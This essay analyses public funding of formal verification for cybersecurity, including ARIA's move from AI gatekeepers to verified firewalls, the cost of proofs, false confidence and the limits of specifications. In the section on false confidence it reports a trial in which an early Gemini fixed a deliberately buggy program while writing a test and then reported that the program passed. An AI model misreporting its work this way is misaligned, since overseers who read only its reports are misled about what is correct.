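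Such a firewall would be useful even if nobody ever built a gatekeeper. It would also work against an AI attacker whose behaviour nobody can model, because the specification describes only the target. The strongest argument for ARIA's change of direction is that researchers would have to work out what one small device will accept, rather than what a powerful AI might do.

The benefit is still limited to attacks that go through the device. Suppose a water company faces a 5% yearly chance of a break-in through its firewall and, independently, a 20% chance of one through a stolen password. Its total risk is

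$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.80 = 24\%.$$

A perfect firewall would cut this to 20%. The gain would be even smaller if the attackers who would have got in through the firewall turned to passwords instead.

Tools are harder to value than products, because their benefit depends on what others do with them later. Ammann wants a database that accepts a new entry only with a proof that it satisfies the rules, so that many AI agents can build on each other's results without trusting one another. Another aim is to handle neural certificates, compact mathematical objects that are found by training a network and imply a property such as stability. Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, which can require an enormous search. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the project with the relational database, a 1970 idea that later became standard in business software.

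This comparison shows how large the payoff might be, though most proposed standards never catch on. ARIA's work on tools is open-source or permissively licensed by default, which makes reuse easier. But somebody must maintain the software after the funding ends in 2027, and Ammann lists this among the programme's unanswered questions.

ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train new models on its tools. A proof checker requires a program to be correct in every case, so it is harder to game than a set of tests. Dalrymple called such training a "win-win", since better models would make the tools more valuable. That leaves out the risk that the training will make models better at reasoning in general, including at finding ways into systems that have no proof. The companies may well do such training anyway, in which case ARIA would add little to either the risk or the benefit.

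Funding partial guarantees can also produce evidence about what is feasible. Under Ammann's current call, teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A central partner then attacks each system. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, so this part of the programme has no results yet.

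ARIA's design is good because a common set of attackers could show how often verified software fails and where, whereas companies choose which proofs to announce. The results would be more convincing if ARIA published the failures too, because the agency has a stake in the outcome. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led the HACMS programme and co-wrote the paper reporting that programme's success.

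Success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence for the original plan, because firewalls need small world models and the objection to gatekeepers has always been that they need large ones. A verified controller for part of a power grid would have tested that objection more directly. ARIA made early success more likely by dropping the second round of physical projects, but it gave up much of what it could have learned about the full plan. That was probably the right choice if serious AI-enabled attacks are near, as Dalrymple and Ammann believe.

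### How far cheaper proofs change the cost

Before the large proofs of October 2026, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimated how large a program people could afford to verify. The essay draws on studies suggesting that the work of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. If $L$ lines took $P$ person-years, then $n$ lines would take

$$P\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2.$$

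Verifying seL4's 10,000 lines took 20 person-years. If effort grows with the square of program size, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, it would take 200, or five years for a team of 40. Without that speedup, Linux, with about 40 million lines, would need 128 million person-years even if seL4 could have been verified in 8.

Under this formula, AI that works 100 times faster lets the same team verify a program only ten times as long. The essay described speed-ups of three to ten times as most plausible over the next few years. It recommended that cautious funders choose widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the SQLite database and the compression library zlib.

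Part of this advice is already out of date, because Anthropic and Theorem have verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib. The formula rests on very little data, mainly from seL4, and applies to proofs of everything a program should do. Most of the 2026 library proofs cover only crashes, so they don't show what a full proof of a large operating system would cost.

The other barriers the essay describes have less to do with speed. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet traffic, yet far more people use the unverified OpenSSL. Moving to miTLS would mean rewriting applications, because its functions are different from OpenSSL's. CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because nobody has verified some of their more aggressive optimisations. When Firefox's developers considered a verified cryptographic library, the style of its code was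 also an obstacle.

AI can help with each of these problems, for example by adapting a verified library to provide the functions that existing programs call, or by updating proofs when the code changes. But a water company may hesitate for months before installing even an urgent security patch. If it never installs the verified firewall, the money spent on the proof hasn't protected anyone there.

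### Whether proved parts add up to a safe whole

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Dickson observes that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond this use of models, because its supporters hope to get very strong proofs and formal guarantees from theirs. Bridge engineers treat their calculations as estimates and add a margin for errors in the model.

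In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepted that the transition to provably safe technology would be very hard and might involve loss of life. He argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. The driverless metro with platform doors and the data centre with a few verified crossings are good examples of this approach.

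Omohundro's reply works for things people can redesign, but it is little help with a city's existing roads, a hospital full of old equipment or the habits of people who use AI. In those settings Dickson's comparison is the better guide, and a funder should expect an improved estimate of the risk rather than a proof that there is none.

The objection is also much stronger against some components than others. A verified image library inside a large unverified program removes one set of bugs, but an attacker can look for others in the surrounding code. A verified separation kernel, like the one on the HACMS helicopter, limits the damage from everything else on the machine. Money for proofs should therefore go first to the boundaries between components, where one guarantee can hold no matter what the other parts do.

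### The risk of false confidence

A proof can make a system more dangerous if people take it to mean more than it does. Suppose a water company has kept its pump controls off the internet. A supplier offers a "formally verified" firewall, and the company connects the pumps. Even if the firewall works perfectly, attackers with stolen passwords may now be able to reach the pumps.

Keles thinks the word "verified" has become less informative because proofs now take so little effort to produce. A researcher who spent years verifying a compiler had a reputation to protect, and others reviewed the work and built on it, so the theorem was unlikely to be trivial. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can read.

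AI can also solve a different problem from the one it was given. In one trial, researchers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the program had passed. Anyone who read only the report would have believed the faulty version was correct.

Keles proposes listing each program's verified properties and everything the proof assumes, instead of calling the software verified. The best recent announcements include such a list. The list helps engineers, but a buyer at a water company may not know which missing property matters. Ammann's arrangement, in which attackers test every funded system under stated assumptions, gives that buyer something easier to understand.

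A buyer also needs evidence that the proof applies to the product. Ammann points out that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in question. If the supplier updates the firewall after the proof is produced, the proof covers a version the customer no longer runs. Attestation could help by having the device report exactly which version it is running.

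False confidence in partial guarantees is a stronger reason to change how people describe and sell them than to withhold funding. The alternative is often a product that has no proof and is sold just as confidently.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because it expected companies to develop the necessary AI without public money. Companies might also produce the proofs without it. According to Keles, the number of verification start-ups has risen sharply, and one of them, Harmonic, now verifies C programs and hardware designs. AI companies have their own reason to take part, since Anthropic presents its library proofs as a defence against AI that can easily find and exploit bugs.

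Whether a funder should decline a grant depends partly on how likely it is that someone else would do the same work anyway. Suppose a £5 million grant would produce a verified firewall that prevents £20 million of damage. If there is a 50% chance that a company would otherwise have built an equally good one just as soon, the grant adds an expected £10 million of protection and is worth making. At 80%, it adds only £4 million, less than it costs. The break-even point is 75%.

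Companies are likely to fund proofs that make good publicity or that customers will pay for, but much less likely to fund the slow work that follows. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a free-rider problem with open-source software, in which everyone who uses a library benefits from its proof but the library's maintainers bear most of the cost. No single company has much reason to keep the proof up to date for the others.

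Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, call for mathematical verification to become a national mission. The free-rider problem supports some public spending, but not on work that Anthropic or Google would have done just as soon without it. Public money adds most when it funds work whose benefits are widely shared and hard to charge for, such as independent attacks on verified products, open models of common processors, and help for utilities that want to install the results.

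### When nobody can write the specification

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns funders against the tempting project of using AI to generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs on a large scale. Much of what these programs should do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and users' memories. An AI that never sees this material can write a replacement, prove that it meets an incomplete specification, and still break something that thousands of businesses depend on.

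*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, begins by distinguishing things that are difficult from things that are "merely expensive". Finding out what a program is for can remain difficult even if proofs become cheap, because the people who use it may never have decided.

One strand of work in Ammann's plan would help people express their goals and then show them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. Another is about how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a limit. These methods might work well for a power grid, because engineers and the public can argue over how many hours of blackout are acceptable, and a computer can show what each choice would cost.

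The approach has less to offer where people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do with persuasion. Protecting the target works well for a pump controller, where a firewall can have an exact list of acceptable messages, but it doesn't help much here. Nobody can write such a list for what a voter may read or what a patient may hear from a chatbot. If the worst risks from AI come through these channels, verifying every power station in the country would not reduce them.

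Cybersecurity still matters, because power and water systems can fail with great loss of life and attackers with AI are a present danger. But money for partial guarantees should not count as money spent on the harms that nobody can specify. Those harms need their own research, much of it without proofs.

Even in cybersecurity, there are alternatives to proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, many of which engineers can prevent by rewriting a program in a language such as Rust. A rewrite may provide most of the same protection for less money, although it can introduce new mistakes and does not show that the program gives correct answers. The essay does not compare the returns from the two approaches. ARIA could do so by paying for a verified version and a rewritten version of the same component and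 having the same attackers test both, much as the compiler study tested CompCert alongside unverified compilers.
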